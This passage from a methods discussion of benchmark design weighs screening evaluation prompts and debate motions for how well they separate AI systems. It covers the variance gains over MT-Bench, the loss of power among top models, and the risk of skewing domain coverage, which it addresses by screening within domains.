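Keeping only items that separate systems well also gets more from a budget. Anand started with 71 prompts written to expose differences, for example by including a false premise or several interacting constraints. GPT-4.1, which wasn't one of the nine judges, scored five systems' answers to each prompt. Anand kept the 38 prompts on which the systems' scores varied most and used 30 of them in the main study.

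Real differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance in scores on the screened prompts, compared with 4.5% on MT-Bench and 19.2% on Arena-Hard. The screened set therefore distinguished systems much better than MT-Bench and about as well as Arena-Hard, which had not been screened this way. The gain was slightly larger with judges from Anthropic than with judges from OpenAI, which made GPT-4.1, so it doesn't only reflect GPT-4.1's preferences.

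Screening also had drawbacks. The order of the systems changed more from prompt to prompt than on MT-Bench, which adds noise to an overall ranking. When Anand compared only ten leading models, real differences between them fell to 1.9% of the variance on the screened set, compared with 15.7% on Arena-Hard. Prompts that separate weak systems from strong ones may not be able to rank the strong ones. As models improve, debate motions could go out of date in the same way.

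In debates, screening would remove extremely lopsided motions, which hardly separate models. But wins and losses are a cruder signal than scores from 0 to 5, so luck would affect the selection more. Suppose an author runs two side-swapped matchups on each candidate motion and keeps it if one model wins all four debates. Even if the models are equally good and every motion is balanced, one motion in eight will pass by chance. Testing more models reduces this problem but costs more. Five models form ten pairs, so one matchup per pair on 200 candidates takes 4,000 debates. Unless other researchers will reuse the suite, that money would usually be better spent on the main experiment.

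The more serious problem is that screening can remove whole topics. Suppose a pool contains 50 motions on trade and 50 on religion, and model A beats model B in 70% of trade debates and 50% of religion debates. A perfect screen for motions that separate the two models would keep all the trade motions and none of the religion motions. A's measured win rate would rise from 60% to 70%, and the results would no longer show that the models are equally good at debating religion.

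An author who wants to screen motions should therefore do it within domains and keep each domain's quota. For example, dropping the least informative quarter of motions in each domain preserves the balance between trade and religion, although it may still remove particular kinds of dispute within each. The trial debates should use models from outside the comparison, for the same reason as with difficulty bands. A domain in which hardly any motion separates the models should stay in the suite, because a tie on religion, for instance, is useful to readers. To estimate how far apart the models are on ordinary disputes, the author must use a random sample of the unscreened pool, since even screening within domains favours motions with large gaps.
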